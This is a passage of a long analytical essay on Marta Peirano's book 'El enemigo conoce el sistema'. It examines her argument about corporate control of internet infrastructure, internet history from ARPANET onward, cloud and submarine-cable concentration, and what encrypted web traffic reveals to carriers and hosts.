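# Marta Peirano's "El enemigo conoce el sistema": who owns the internet's infrastructure and what power it gives them

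## The book, its author and its central argument

*El enemigo conoce el sistema* ("The enemy knows the system") is a book by the Spanish journalist Marta Peirano about the internet and the companies that control it. Debate, an imprint of Penguin Random House, published it in 2019 with the subtitle *Manipulación de ideas, personas e influencias después de la economía de la atención* (roughly, "manipulation of ideas, people and influence after the attention economy"). The book covers subjects from phone addiction to election propaganda, and Peirano treats the internet's infrastructure as the basis for all of them. This infrastructure consists of the cables, exchange points, data centres and servers, and the protocols (shared technical rules) that link them. She argues that a few companies now control a network that began as a public research project, that hardly anyone outside them knows how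 it works, and that this gives them unaccountable political power.

Peirano came to the subject through journalism and through teaching people to encrypt their messages. She ran the culture section of the newspaper ADN's website. In 2015 she joined the online newspaper eldiario.es, where she was head of culture and technology and later deputy editor, according to CCCB Lab's *Marta Peirano*, a profile from a Barcelona cultural centre. She also founded the Berlin CryptoParty, one of a worldwide series of free encryption workshops that the Australian journalist Asher Wolf began in 2012. Some biographies, such as Hay Festival's *Marta Peirano in conversation with Alejandro Santos* (2020), wrongly credit her with founding CryptoParty as a whole. Kalandraka's *O inimigo conhece o sistema*, the publisher's sheet for the Portuguese edition, correctly credits her with only the Berlin one. Her earlier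 book *El pequeño libro rojo del activista en la red* (Roca Editorial, 2015) is a cryptography handbook for journalists and activists, with a foreword by Edward Snowden, the former US intelligence contractor who leaked the National Security Agency's surveillance files in 2013. In 2019 Peirano turned from helping individuals protect their own computers to writing about machines that readers cannot configure.

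The book has seven parts. Petronio, who assessed it for New Spanish Books, a guide to new Spanish titles, and Martínez Rosella (2021), in *El enemigo conoce el sistema*, a review for the philosophy journal SCIO, between them describe the contents like this:

1. **Addiction:** how apps hold people at the screen, with comparisons to the flavour engineering behind processed food and to the box in which the psychologist B. F. Skinner conditioned animals.
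2. **Infrastructures:** how the internet arose and who runs it now, on the principle that architecture is the language of power and its layout gives away the builder's intentions.
3. **Surveillance:** how free services in exchange for data led to phones that report where their owners sleep, work and shop.
4. **Algorithm:** how opaque automatic rules sort people, and how they can reinforce the prejudices in the data behind them.
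5. **Revolution:** the fight between free culture and the companies that made money from it, with Apple's Steve Jobs and the open-source promoter Tim O'Reilly as "toxic" visionaries.
6. **Business model:** cookies, targeted advertising and the data brokers who trade in personal records.
7. **Manipulation:** propaganda and disinformation, from the Third Reich to secret WhatsApp groups.

Petronio takes addiction to be the book's thesis, but Peirano told Adolfo Moreno (2019) in the La Marea interview *Con la crisis climática, las fronteras serán muy fluidas y podrán vigilar* that companies design their platforms to extract data, and that addiction is only a tool for doing so. Penguin Random House's official description also opens with servers, antennas and fibre-optic cables. Neither reviewer is a safe substitute for the book on points of fact (Martínez Rosella says that Facebook owns the data-analysis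 company Palantir, which it never has), but they agree on the book's parts and its general argument.

### How a message gets from a phone to a server

Peirano's argument depends on how data travels. Suppose someone in Seville posts a photograph to a social network whose servers are in Virginia.

The phone first has to turn the network's name, which people can remember, into an address, the number that machines use to find it on the internet. It sends the name to the domain name system (DNS), a directory split across many computers, and gets the number back. In *Hacia una nueva ilustración digital europea*, a 2022 working paper for Fundación Carolina and Oxfam Intermón, Peirano likens the DNS to a telephone operator who connects the number a caller wants with the physical telephone.

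Next the phone cuts the photograph into packets, small pieces of data labeled with the sender's address, the recipient's address and the piece's place in the sequence. The old telephone network held a line open between two callers for as long as they talked. With packet switching, pieces of many people's messages share the same lines, can take different routes, and come back together at the far end. This follows two sets of rules, together called TCP/IP. The internet protocol (IP) covers how packets are addressed and forwarded from one machine to the next. The transmission control protocol (TCP) covers how they are numbered, checked for complete arrival, and resent if lost.

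The packets go by radio to an antenna and from there into the phone company's fibre-optic cables. At each junction a router, a computer dedicated to this job, reads the destination on the label and passes the packet along. No company's network reaches everywhere, so the Spanish operator eventually has to hand the packets to another network, often at an exchange point, a building where many networks connect. Then they cross the Atlantic through a submarine cable.

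In her 2022 paper, Peirano writes that TCP/IP recalculates the route data takes according to traffic, available bandwidth and the number of machines taking part. This is somewhat idealised. Routers can send data around a broken cable, but network operators set the preferences and may well choose a cheap partner over a short path. *The myth of the decentralised internet* describes modern routing as a complex graph run by several centres of power that coordinate with one another. Ownership and contracts therefore affect how data travels through the cables, even before social networks are involved.

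In Virginia the packets reach a data centre, a building full of servers that store and process data. The social network may own the building. Smaller companies usually rent space and computing power from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, which runs data centres and charges customers for what they use. "The cloud" means these computers, which belong to someone else and sit in a physical place. TCP puts the packets back in order, software stores the photograph, and the social network decides which of its members will see it. The social network is a platform, a service through which other people's content, goods or messages pass.

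Encryption protects the photograph on the way, but the networks that carry the packets must still read the addresses, and the company at the far end logs who connected, when and from where. Such data about a communication, as distinct from its content, is called metadata. In the 2022 paper, Peirano gives the example of a European ministry that uses an American cloud. Even with the documents encrypted, the provider's systems record where members of the government are each time they log in.

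Peirano sometimes conflates carrying packets with choosing content. In the 2022 paper she writes that recommendation algorithms are "de facto" replacing TCP/IP. This is literally wrong, because a recommendation algorithm runs on a platform's servers and ranks posts, and every post still travels by TCP/IP. She seems to mean that a private ranking, rather than a public standard, now determines what reaches people. That is a fair description of a social network, but a poor one of email or of a website that someone visits directly.

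### The enemy in the title

The book's title comes from Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory. In his 1949 paper *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, he gave a mathematical account of codes and wrote that "we shall assume that the enemy knows the system being used". He meant by "enemy" anyone who might intercept a message, and by "system" the whole set of ways in which a given method can scramble a text, together with the likelihood of each. The enemy lacks only the key, the particular setting that sender and receiver have chosen.

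If a cipher swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, an enemy who knows the method still faces 26! possible keys, a number with 27 digits. The cipher is weak even so, because English is so repetitive that, by Shannon's calculation, about 30 letters of intercepted text are enough, in theory, to single out one solution. Keeping the method secret would not have protected it for long. Shannon defended the assumption that the enemy knows the system as "pessimistic and hence safe", and also as realistic, since a designer must expect others to find out the method eventually. The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* traces the idea to Auguste Kerckhoffs, a nineteenth-century student of military codes, and draws from it the practical rule that all the security should lie in the key.

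Shannon advised designers not to count on the other side's ignorance, but Peirano's advice is for users. In *Tackling Climate Change With Communal Technologies*, an interview from about three months after the book came out, she told Taube and Woznicki, "I take a different approach", and argued that people cannot rely on the security, availability or goals of infrastructure they do not know. The companies that own the network understand it, while the people who depend on it don't. Penguin Random House summarises this in its description of the book: "El enemigo conoce el sistema pero nosotros no" (the enemy knows the system but we do not).

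Petronio gives a looser version, in which whoever builds a system keeps the keys from its users and is therefore always their enemy. That would make every engineer an enemy by definition. Peirano's own wording in the interview is more careful and better, because it makes depending on an unknown system a bad idea even if the owner isn't hostile. She also calls the companies' aims hostile (data extraction, mass manipulation and, increasingly, control of populations), but that is a separate claim about what they do and needs its own evidence.

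The inversion also turns Shannon's working assumption, which a prudent designer adopts whether or not it is true, into a claim of fact about who knows what. That claim would be false for the basic rules of the internet, since anyone can read the specifications of TCP/IP. It is more convincing for what companies do on top of those rules, such as how they rank posts, what they record, and what goes on inside their data centres.

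### The argument, step by step

Peirano does not lay her case out as a proof. Put in order from the 2019 interviews and the publisher's description, it runs:

1. Society depends on the internet's infrastructure for almost everything it does.
2. A small and shrinking number of companies control that infrastructure.
3. Those companies hide it physically, legally and behind metaphors such as "the cloud".
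4. People cannot govern what they cannot see.
5. *Conclusion:* ownership of the infrastructure therefore becomes power without accountability.

Few people would dispute that people depend on the network. In 2022 Peirano supported the point by citing the pandemic, when people worked, taught their children and looked after their parents online, and a 2008 European directive that counts as critical any infrastructure whose loss would seriously damage a member state's vital social functions. In her conversation with Taube and Woznicki, she warned that when people rely on infrastructure they do not own, know or legislate, "Puerto Rico happens. Thousands of people die." She presumably had in mind Hurricane Maria in 2017. But a public corporation owned the electricity grid that collapsed there, so the case illustrates dependence much better than the dangers of private ownership.

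A company can control internet infrastructure in several ways. It can own a cable outright, own a share of it, or buy much of its capacity. Peirano's 2022 paper separates these three in a table of the cables in which Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have a stake. Renting out servers is another kind of control.

Peirano has most to say about concealment, but her argument is weakest on physical concealment. Penguin Random House's text describes the technology as buried, submerged or camouflaged, with data centres behind barbed wire. But companies bury cables to protect them, and the consultancy TeleGeography maps the submarine ones. Peirano herself cites its map in 2022. What the machines do is hidden, and her legal point about this is stronger. In the Berlin interview she said that "The Cloud is an embassy", because the companies use intellectual property law much as a state uses the Vienna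 Convention of 1961, which keeps local police out of diplomatic premises. She says European authorities cannot enter the servers even when they have proof of illegal activity there.

Peirano told La Marea that people discuss the internet using words made up by marketing agencies rather than those of the engineers who built it. Many people who hear "the cloud" imagine a kind of ether with particles of data floating in it, some of them their own. She said that over fifteen years such terms had become a completely opaque layer between people and the system, "y es deliberado" (and it is deliberate). Her point about opacity is persuasive, because someone who pictures an ether will not think to ask where the building is, who owns it or which country's law applies. Her claim of intent is harder to accept, since she offers no evidence for it in either interview, such as a company document, and a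 metaphor can mislead without anyone having planned it. Misleading pictures of the network also did not begin with marketing. *this internet, on the ground* discusses an early comparison with motorways, in which trucks drive around a bombed road, and argues that the comparison made the project ideological by tying it to national pride in another new infrastructure.

The argument then depends on how Peirano connects seeing with governing. In 2019 she said, "You cannot police what you cannot see". In the 2022 paper, the claim is that Europeans cannot regulate infrastructure that they do not own and that intellectual property law shields from inspection. This combines a claim about ownership with one about access, but regulation can work without ownership. States regulate banks and drug companies that they do not own, because the law lets inspectors in. Peirano's own definition of sovereignty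 in that paper is a right of access, intervention, regulation and oversight, which does not require public ownership. On that definition, a regulator with the power, staff and expertise to inspect a data centre could remove much of the problem even if Amazon still owned the building. Her case for public or communal ownership therefore needs a further reason, for instance that inspectors will always lag behind the companies, or that an owner can threaten to switch off a service.

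In the 2019 interview, she calls the result "capitalism without democracy, power without responsibility". She has made similar criticisms since. The 2022 paper warns of foreign technologies that exercise power without responsibilities over European territory. Peirano and Lovink (2023), *Pensar la ruptura y las alternativas al capitalismo de plataformas*, a conversation with the Dutch media theorist Geert Lovink, criticises rules that no public institution has mediated and no administration oversees.

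Peirano considers this urgent because of climate change. She told La Marea that *El enemigo conoce el sistema* is "a book about climate change" because the companies are building their surveillance apparatus in anticipation of it. She expects great numbers of people to move and borders to become fluid, and says whoever can track those people will also manage scarce resources such as water. Kalandraka's sheet for the Galician edition, *O inimigo coñece o sistema*, goes further and describes a crisis in which such tools are used to decide who has the right to be in a place. Peirano is both making a forecast and guessing at the companies' motive, and the interviews give little support for the guess. Advertising revenue explains most of the same data collection. But her five steps don't depend on the guess, since a company that collects location data for advertising will still have it when borders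 close.

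## From ARPANET to a few companies: her history and its critics

Peirano tells the internet's history as a loss, in which the public paid for a network that nobody could control and a few companies ended up controlling it. The fullest openly available version is her 2022 paper. She wrote it as a restatement, three years after the book, to serve as a basis for debate about Europe's digital future. The paper covers the years after 1995 only briefly, and two interviews from 2019 fill part of the gap. She gets several dates and credits wrong, and the historical record generally supports her account of what happened better than her explanation of why.

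### Baran's design and the first message

Peirano starts with the Cold War. President Eisenhower created the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. At the RAND Corporation, a research institute with Air Force contracts, the engineer Paul Baran designed a form of packet switching. She says it was meant to stop an enemy from capturing information or taking over communications, and to keep government agencies in contact even if a nuclear bomb fell. In her account, Baran's system linked the computers of ARPANET, ARPA's network. On 29 October 1969, Leonard Kleinrock and his student Charley Kline sent the first message across it, from the University of California, Los Angeles, to the Stanford Research Institute.

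Baran did have nuclear war in mind. In a centralised network every message passes through one hub, so one bomb can disable it. A decentralised network has several hubs, but each is still a good target. In Baran's distributed network, each station connects to a few neighbours, like a knot in a fishnet, and messages go around whatever the enemy has destroyed. An attacker would have to hit "n of n stations", as his 1964 paper put it (quoted in The Conversation's *How the internet was born*). Analogue signals fade when many stations relay them, so Baran concluded that everything had to be digital, as he recalled in the History of Computer Communications. But nobody built his network. *An Interview with Paul Baran* (O'Neill, 1990) records the objections he met and his decision in 1966 not to go ahead.

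Baran told Wired that ARPANET began with Bob Taylor, an ARPA manager whose terminals each connected to a different computer and who wanted one terminal to reach them all. Baran said the story about nuclear strikes was wrong. Taylor also denied that war was the motive, according to Veà's *Cómo creamos internet*, a Spanish-language history based on more than 320 interviews with pioneers. In 1968, ARPA requested bids for a way to link computers at different sites so that they could exchange data and files, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Beginning, There Was Arpanet* (1997).

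These denials come mostly from engineers, but the Pentagon funded the network. Stephen Lukasik, ARPA's director from 1971 to 1974, told an interviewer for DARPA (2007) that the network had "several rationales", including sharing computers, databases and software. He also said the agency had hired J.C.R. Licklider, the psychologist whose vision lay behind the network, to work on military command and control. In a 2011 article, summarised in MacNabb's reading notes, Lukasik gave more weight to the military side, including survivable control of US nuclear forces. I think these accounts are compatible, because the engineers wanted to share expensive machines and the agency had to give Congress and the generals a reason to fund them.

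Whichever motive lay behind it, ARPANET was not Baran's network. *A Brief History of the Internet* (Leiner, Cerf and colleagues, 1999) describes three groups that worked on packet switching in the 1960s without knowing of one another: Kleinrock's at MIT, Baran's at RAND, and Donald Davies's at Britain's National Physical Laboratory. Lawrence Roberts, who planned ARPANET, had connected a computer in Massachusetts to one in California in 1965 and found the telephone system hopeless for the job. He learned about Baran only in 1967, from Davies's colleague Roger Scantlebury, at the conference where Roberts presented his own plan. According to the History of Computer Communications, Baran had called his pieces of data "message-blocks", and Davies coined "packet switching". A working group under Steve Crocker, rather than Baran or Davies, developed the first rules for communication between ARPANET's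 computers and finished them in December 1970.

Kleinrock and Roberts are two of the nine people who wrote that history, so it is hardly neutral about credit. Still, in its account Baran is a predecessor whose work Roberts discovered late. Like Peirano, Cabello Fernández-Delgado (2012) gives him more credit, writing in *Tirando del ovillo de la red* that ARPA carried out his project. The mistake matters more for Peirano than for most writers, because if the network was designed to resist capture, later private control looks like a betrayal of its purpose, which it does not if the network was designed to share scarce computers.

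### AT&T's refusal and the switch to TCP/IP

Peirano writes that the Defense Department had lost interest in the network by 1969. In 1973, when the network had 40 nodes, the government tried to sell it to the telephone company AT&T. AT&T's engineers replied that they could not use or sell a product without direct control over its transmissions. The military network became public infrastructure because AT&T, the obvious private buyer, turned it down.

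She cites no source for the refusal, though an attempted sale would fit the agency's usual practice. Lukasik told DARPA that ARPA was supposed to start things and move on, and he had negotiated the transfer of a radio telescope to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds basic science. But he contradicts her on the loss of interest. He said many military organisations joined ARPANET between 1972 and 1974 and spent their own money on the equipment.

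Peirano then says that academics, and not the military, designed the network people use now. Academics did do much of the work, but on military contracts and for a programme that had to cope with jamming. Robert Kahn joined ARPA in 1972 and wanted to connect ARPANET with radio and satellite networks. ARPANET's rules were designed for one reliable network and stopped working if packets went missing, but radio links often lose packets, for example when an enemy jams the signal or a tunnel blocks it. In 1973 Kahn asked Vint Cerf, then at Stanford, to help him design what became TCP/IP. They circulated a first version that September at a meeting of the International Network Working Group, and ARPA paid teams at Stanford, University College London and the engineering firm BBN to implement it.

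Part of Peirano's Cold War story applies to work done a few years later than she places it. A note in the Internet Society's *A Brief History of the Internet* (1997), another edition of the pioneers' history, calls the story linking ARPANET to nuclear war a "false rumor", but adds that the later work on joining networks did emphasise survival, even if large parts of the networks were lost.

Peirano dates the adoption of TCP/IP to "la última noche de 1983" (the last night of 1983), which is a year late. ARPANET switched to the protocol on 1 January 1983, according to Leiner and colleagues, and Cabello Fernández-Delgado gives the same day. Peirano also credits the decision to the International Network Working Group, but the Defense Department had made TCP/IP its standard in 1980, and ARPANET's own community planned the change for years. Every machine had to convert at once or rely on makeshift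 connections, and some people afterwards wore badges reading "I survived the TCP/IP transition".

The years after that support Peirano's case for the internet's public origins better than the AT&T anecdote does. Xerox, IBM and the computer maker DEC all had their own networking systems, and the internet could plausibly have run on one company's private rules. In 1985 the NSF made TCP/IP compulsory on NSFNET, its new network for universities. Any university that took NSF money for a connection had to open it to all qualified users on campus. The NSF spent $200 million on the programme between 1986 and 1995, and by 1990 TCP/IP had displaced most of its competitors. Veà warns against crediting public bodies alone, since private money built some of the pieces. Xerox, for instance, joined several networks with its own protocol in 1975. But public bodies chose the open standard and paid to spread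 it.

### Privatisation, the crash and free services

Peirano dates the end of the public period to 1995 but doesn't explain how it ended. That year the NSF closed its backbone, the long-distance lines at the centre of the network, and commercial carriers took over the traffic. According to Leiner and colleagues, Stephen Wolff, who took charge of NSFNET in 1986, wanted from the start a network that would not depend on federal money. So public officials planned the handover, and no company had to seize the network. The handover alone did not produce today's giants, since Google did not exist until 1998 and Facebook until 2004.

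Peirano next points to the dotcom crash, when the Nasdaq share index lost more than three quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. In 2019 she told Taube and Woznicki that the internet had caught a "fungus infection" in that crisis, "when its immune system was weak", and that the infection spread as heroin and casinos do, amid austerity and inequality. She does not say what the immune system was. Shoshana Zuboff, the American scholar who popularised the term "surveillance capitalism", explained the same step more plainly in an interview with Barranco (2020) for La Vanguardia. In her account, small companies were trying to work out how to make money online when the bubble burst and investors pulled out. The firms were desperate and had no time, and advertising targeted with users' data was a quick way to earn money.

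Peirano's own example is Blogger, Google's free service for publishing a blog. She told La Marea that the internet's surveillance economy began when Google offered it, and that bloggers like her were working for Google for nothing. The writer got a free site, and Google got a record of who read it and pages that could carry advertisements. Blogger illustrates this bargain well, but it is a bit late as a starting point, because Google bought it in 2003 and had been selling advertisements beside its search results since 2000.

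Peirano says much less in these texts about the security state that grew up after the attacks of September 2001. She writes that the companies that made fortunes from data also facilitated the mass surveillance that Snowden exposed, and she compares the US Patriot Act with a 2017 Chinese law that obliges citizons and organisations to help state intelligence. She doesn't say whether the agencies shaped the companies' business or took data the companies had already collected. The difference matters because Snowden's files are good evidence of what the agencies wanted but much weaker evidence of why Google stored the data.

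Peirano's history ends with the cloud. In the La Marea interview she called Amazon's shop a front for its true business, hosting the internet, and said its cheap home cameras give the company countless eyes working for free. She told Taube and Woznicki that the data extraction industry had developed cloud infrastructure for itself. But data extraction explains the cloud less well than the rest of her history, because cloud providers get paid even if they never look at what their customers store.

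### Body, language and culture

In 2022 Peirano wrote that new private infrastructure is meant to replace the network's original structure in three respects: its *body*, the cables and data centres; its *language*, with recommendation algorithms displacing TCP/IP; and its *culture*, which platforms impose through how they distribute and moderate content.

The internet's physical infrastructure was partly private from the beginning. By her own account, the first ARPANET message crossed an AT&T telephone line. Her history fits Europe better, where state telephone monopolies built the networks. She says their successors, such as Telefónica and Deutsche Telekom, went on treating cables as a public service even after privatisation began there in 1997. The kind of owner changed in the five years or so before she wrote, when Google, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft took the lead in new cables, mainly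 to get fast connections between their own data centres and the main exchange points.

Recommendation algorithms don't replace TCP/IP, and in the same section Peirano concedes that the internet still technically runs on it. Cerf's prologue to Veà compares the internet to an electricity grid, which supplies any appliance that meets a few simple standards. By that comparison, a recommendation algorithm is one more appliance. The network's designers deliberately built it to carry packets without identifying what they contain.

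Peirano adds that freedom, privacy, security and resilience guided the original protocols. Kahn's radio problem shows that resilience did, but privacy, at least in the modern sense, did not. TCP/IP carried data unencrypted, so anyone along the route could read the contents of a packet even though the network itself ignored them. Engineers added encryption later.

The same paper contains better support for her second claim. Email runs on open protocols, so a person with one provider can write to a person with any other. The big messaging services grew up without a shared protocol, and someone on WhatsApp could not write to someone on iMessage. In these applications, which run on top of TCP/IP, companies did put closed systems where an open one might have been.

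On culture, Peirano objects that platforms moderate by obscure manuals that neither courts nor journalists can check. Her best evidence is a 2021 Wall Street Journal investigation, which found that Facebook kept a list of 5.8 million prominent users exempt from its normal moderation. She also cites the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, through which the large platforms share a database of terrorist images and videos. The database began with material mostly from Islamic State and Al Qaeda, and she fears that after the attack on the US Capitol it could extend to far vaguer cases. These are serious objections to private rule-making, but the older culture is a poor standard of comparison. The early networks, including ARPANET, served what Leiner and colleagues call "closed communities of scholars" and never had to moderate a few billion strangers.

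### Did anyone plan it?

Peirano told La Marea that the infrastructure is designed for control and data recording rather than efficiency. Economists explain more simply why so few companies run so much of it, without assuming that anyone wants to control people.

Part of the reason is economies of scale, which favour companies that are already large. A search engine must index the web whether it has a thousand users or a billion, and each extra search costs almost nothing. Data centres and ocean cables would ruin a small firm, but a big one can spread their cost over many customers.

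Network effects also favour large social platforms. A service with *n* members has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who could talk to each other, so 10 members make 45 pairs and 100 make 4,950. The formula exaggerates the value of size, since most pairs never talk, but a new service still has to persuade people to leave the one their friends use. In *Después de internet*, Terranova (2025) describes how these effects let successful platforms create monopolies, surrounded by smaller businesses that depend on them entirely. Her examples include Google's advertising programmes, Amazon's marketplace and the app stores.

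The leading companies then bought their challengers. Regulators in the US and Europe let Facebook acquire Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. Peirano herself makes this point in 2022, writing about "adquisiciones asesinas" (killer acquisitions) and saying that nobody will ever know what Instagram or WhatsApp would have become on their own. The internet's openness probably contributed to this concentration too, because TCP/IP lets anyone build a service without permission but doesn't stop one service from absorbing the rest.

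I find this explanation more convincing than a plan for social control, and Peirano's later paper gives it some support. If the companies lay cables to speed up traffic between their own data centres, they are building for their own efficiency. But they did plan some things. Google deliberately tried to keep out competitors, and in August 2024 a US federal judge ruled that it had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, in part by paying Apple and others to make its search engine the default. In November 2025, however, another judge rejected the US government's claim that Meta, Facebook's parent company, held an illegal monopoly. Recording data was also deliberate, since engineers had to decide to keep it. Peirano is right about the recording, but she hasn't yet shown that its purpose was to control the population.

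Most of her sequence holds whether the companies wanted power over people or only their money. Public money developed the common protocols and spread them, officials handed the backbone to commercial carriers in 1995, and after the crash companies learned to fund free services with advertising and data. Intelligence agencies drew on what those companies held, and the largest of them went on to build cables and clouds. A firm that came to run essential infrastructure through luck and low prices can still cut off a customer. The motive matters more for deciding what to do next. If bad intentions caused the concentration, better owners might fix it, but economies of scale and network effects would also concentrate a public or European network in a few large operators.

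## Does owning cables, data centres and clouds give the power she describes?

Peirano's history ends with a few companies running much of the network. Whether that gives them political power depends on how much of it they hold, what they can see, and whether they or their governments can use it against the people who depend on them.

### How concentrated is the infrastructure?

One unproven figure associated with the 2019 book is that 70% of the world's internet traffic passes through northern Virginia. Martínez Rosella repeats it in her review and places the traffic in an opaque cloud in Fairfax County. Peirano did not invent the figure, which neighbouring Loudoun County has used in its marketing. AFP was still repeating it in December 2025, in *In Data Center Alley, AI sows building boom, doubts*. Virginia's economic development agency also uses it but could not tell Cardinal News (2025)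 where it came from. A marketing executive at a local data-centre company told Data Center Knowledge that it "actually can't be proven".

The figure may have been true in the 1990s. LIRNEasia's *Physical underpinnings of the Internet* quotes an article that connects it with MAE-East, one of the earliest exchange points, at Tysons Corner. Tysons Corner is in Fairfax County, which might explain why the review names Fairfax when most of the data centres are now in Loudoun.

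Stronge (2019), in *Does 70% of the World's Internet Traffic Flow Through Virginia?*, checked the claim against network data from TeleGeography, where he is head of research. Only 23% of the world's international internet capacity connected to the United States, and the Washington area had about 9% of that, or about 2% of the world total. This figure understates Virginia's importance, because traffic can land in New York or Miami and continue inland, and because international capacity excludes traffic within the United States, but these omissions are unlikely to account for the gap between 2% and 70%. A member of SIGCIS (2019), a mailing list for historians of computing, pointed out that China alone had close to a billion internet users, whose traffic was unlikely to go through Virginia.

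Northern Virginia does have more data centres than anywhere else. Cardinal News reports that it had 4,140 megawatts of capacity in 2024, compared with 1,860 for Beijing in second place. The state legislature's researchers put its share of the world total at 13%, a figure Peirano could have used to make her point.

Her other figure comes from the La Marea interview, where she said that Amazon hosted 46% of the Western world's internet the last time she looked. She named no source. The research firm Gartner had estimated that Amazon took about 48% of world spending on rented computing infrastructure in 2018, so she may have mistaken a share of spending for a share of the internet. TechnologyChecker, in *How Much of the Internet Runs on AWS?* (2026), estimates that Amazon's cloud carries only 3.4% of all internet traffic. This is a rough estimate from a commercial website, and traffic is a poor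 guide to dependence. Netflix sends its films from its own machines, many of them inside local internet providers' networks, so most of its data never passes through Amazon. But it runs its accounts and recommendations on Amazon's computers and would be in serious trouble without them.

The analyst firm Synergy Research Group estimates that businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*). Amazon took 26% of this spending, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Alibaba and Oracle had 4% each, SpaceX 3%, and Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce 2% each. Another twelve companies had about 1% each.

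The Herfindahl-Hirschman index turns such a list into a single number. It is the sum of the squared percentages, so one large company counts for far more than several small ones with the same total, and a monopoly scores 10,000. For the cloud market:

26² + 19² + 16² + 2(4²) + 3² + 3(2²) + 12(1²) = 1,358

Smaller firms share the remaining 10% and would add about ten points at most. Rounding in the published shares could move the result by several dozen points. US merger agencies call a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 points and highly concentrated above that, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*. The world cloud market is therefore moderately concentrated, and has recently become slightly less so. In Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), the three leaders had 29%, 20% and 13%, which contributed 1,410 points.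 A year later they contributed 1,293, which does not fit Peirano's picture of a shrinking number of owners.

But a hospital in Seville doesn't really shop in the world market. If we remove the seven Chinese companies on the list and scale up the other shares to fill the gap, the index rises to about 1,650, still a little below the threshold. The index also doesn't measure how hard it is for a customer to move years of data and software to a competitor. And it measures concentration among companies, whereas Peirano often worries about governments. American companies have at least 79% of the market, and they are all subject to the same courts and sanctions.

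The submarine cables look more concentrated, at least by use. In 2022, Peirano said that large American content and cloud companies used 64% of bandwidth. She was right about the trend. TeleGeography's *International Bandwidth Demand Surpasses 6.4 Pbps* reports that traditional backbone carriers still accounted for most of the demand as recently as 2016. Mauldin (2026) reports in *Connecting the AI Revolution* that content and cloud companies used 75% of the international capacity in service by 2025. His category is slightly wider than Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon because it also includes AI companies.

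A company can use a cable without owning it. Solera Navarro (2023), in *Ofuscación. Tácticas de resistencia frente al capitalismo de vigilancia*, wrongly says that the companies which control the data centres have exclusive ownership of the cables. Google is the sole owner of six of the twenty cables in Peirano's own 2022 table, and the other three companies are not the sole owner of any. The companies have bought more since. Mauldin (2026), in *A (Refreshed) List of Content Providers' Submarine Cable Holdings*, counts over 60 cables in which content providers have a stake, up from 20 in 2017. González (2024), in *4 000 terabits under the sea*, cites The Economist for a TeleGeography count of about 550 active or planned cables worldwide in late 2023. So these companies have a stake in roughly one cable in nine, though many of theirs are new and carry far more than old ones.

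They also still need telecoms carriers, which supply the long overland routes and the final connection to homes and offices, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscalers Dominance of Subsea Cable Capacity to Increase in the AI Era*. Cable manufacture, which Peirano says little about, is more concentrated than cable ownership. Three manufacturers had supplied 90% of all new cable since 2017, according to *Cables submarinos* (2022), an overview from CIDOB, a Barcelona research institute.

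### Who can read an encrypted page request?

Along with the Virginia figure, Martínez Rosella claims that the cloud has to read the traffic in order to direct it. If that were true, anyone who owned enough cables and routers could read almost everything people do online.

Suppose someone in Madrid opens a page about depression on a medical charity's website. The charity runs the site on a machine it rents from Amazon in Virginia. The page's address begins with "https", which means the browser and server encrypt what they exchange, using a protocol called TLS (Transport Layer Security).

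The browser first looks up the site's address in the domain name system. The reader's access provider can see this lookup unless she has switched on encrypted lookups. The browser then contacts the server, and the two agree on a key without sending it. In the classic version of the method, both use the same very large prime number *p* and base *g*. The browser picks a secret number *a* and sends the remainder when *g*ᵃ is divided by *p*. The server picks a secret *b* and sends the remainder for *g*ᵇ. Each side raises the number it received to the power of its own secret and divides by *p* again. Both get the remainder for *g*ᵃᵇ, from which they make the key. Someone who copies both messages from the cable still has neither secret, and no known method for ordinary computers could recover one in a useful time if *p* is well chosen. Modern browsers use a faster variant, often combined with a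 method meant to withstand quantum computers.

The server also sends a certificate, signed by an authority the browser trusts, to prove that it controls the charity's web address. One machine may host many sites, so the browser usually has to name the one it wants before encryption starts, and anybody along the route can read that name. From then on the companies involved can read different things:

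| Company | What it can normally read | What it normally can't read |
|---|---|---|
| Access provider in Madrid | The subscriber's identity, the addresses at both ends, the time, the amount of data and usually the site's name | Which page she opened and anything she typed |
| Cable owner | The addresses, times and amounts of data, and often the site's name, if it inspects the traffic and nobody has encrypted the whole link | The page, what she typed and the subscriber's name |
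| Cloud host (Amazon) | Which customer rents the machine, which addresses connect to it, when, and how much data they exchange | The page, as long as only the charity's own software decrypts it and Amazon does not look inside the machine |
| Platform (the charity's site) | The page, anything she types, her internet address and her account if she has one | Her identity, if she doesn't log in or give it |

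A request from Buenos Aires would cross different cables, but the same companies would see the same kinds of thing.

So whoever routes traffic must read the address, but the rest of the claim is false for an encrypted page. Addresses can still reveal a lot. A provider that sees a customer visit a depression charity's site at three every morning can guess why without knowing which page she read. The amount and timing of the data can sometimes reveal the page too, since pages differ in size. Solera Navarro notes that devices produce this metadata automatically, so people have little control over it.

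The claim was closer to the truth when Snowden leaked his files in 2013, because much of the web was unencrypted. CIDOB mentions the cable tapping that he attributed to American and British agencies, which nobody formally denied. The Washington Post reported that year that the agencies had copied data from unencrypted private links between Google's data centres. Google then encrypted the links. The agencies had taken the data even though Google ran the links, so controlling a link does not guarantee control over who reads the data on it.

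Peirano's suspicion is much better founded for cloud hosts than for cables. The charity's server has to decrypt the request before it can answer, and that happens on Amazon's hardware. Amazon could in principle inspect the machine's memory, although its contracts forbid this and some newer chips encrypt memory to prevent it. If the charity also pays Amazon to handle the encryption, as many customers do, Amazon's systems routinely process the readable text.

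Even so, the companies that profit most from personal data mostly get it without owning the networks that carry it. If the charity has added Google's visitor-counting software to its pages, the reader's browser may send the page's address directly to Google. Google would receive it even if the Spanish state owned every cable between Madrid and Virginia.

### Cutting people off

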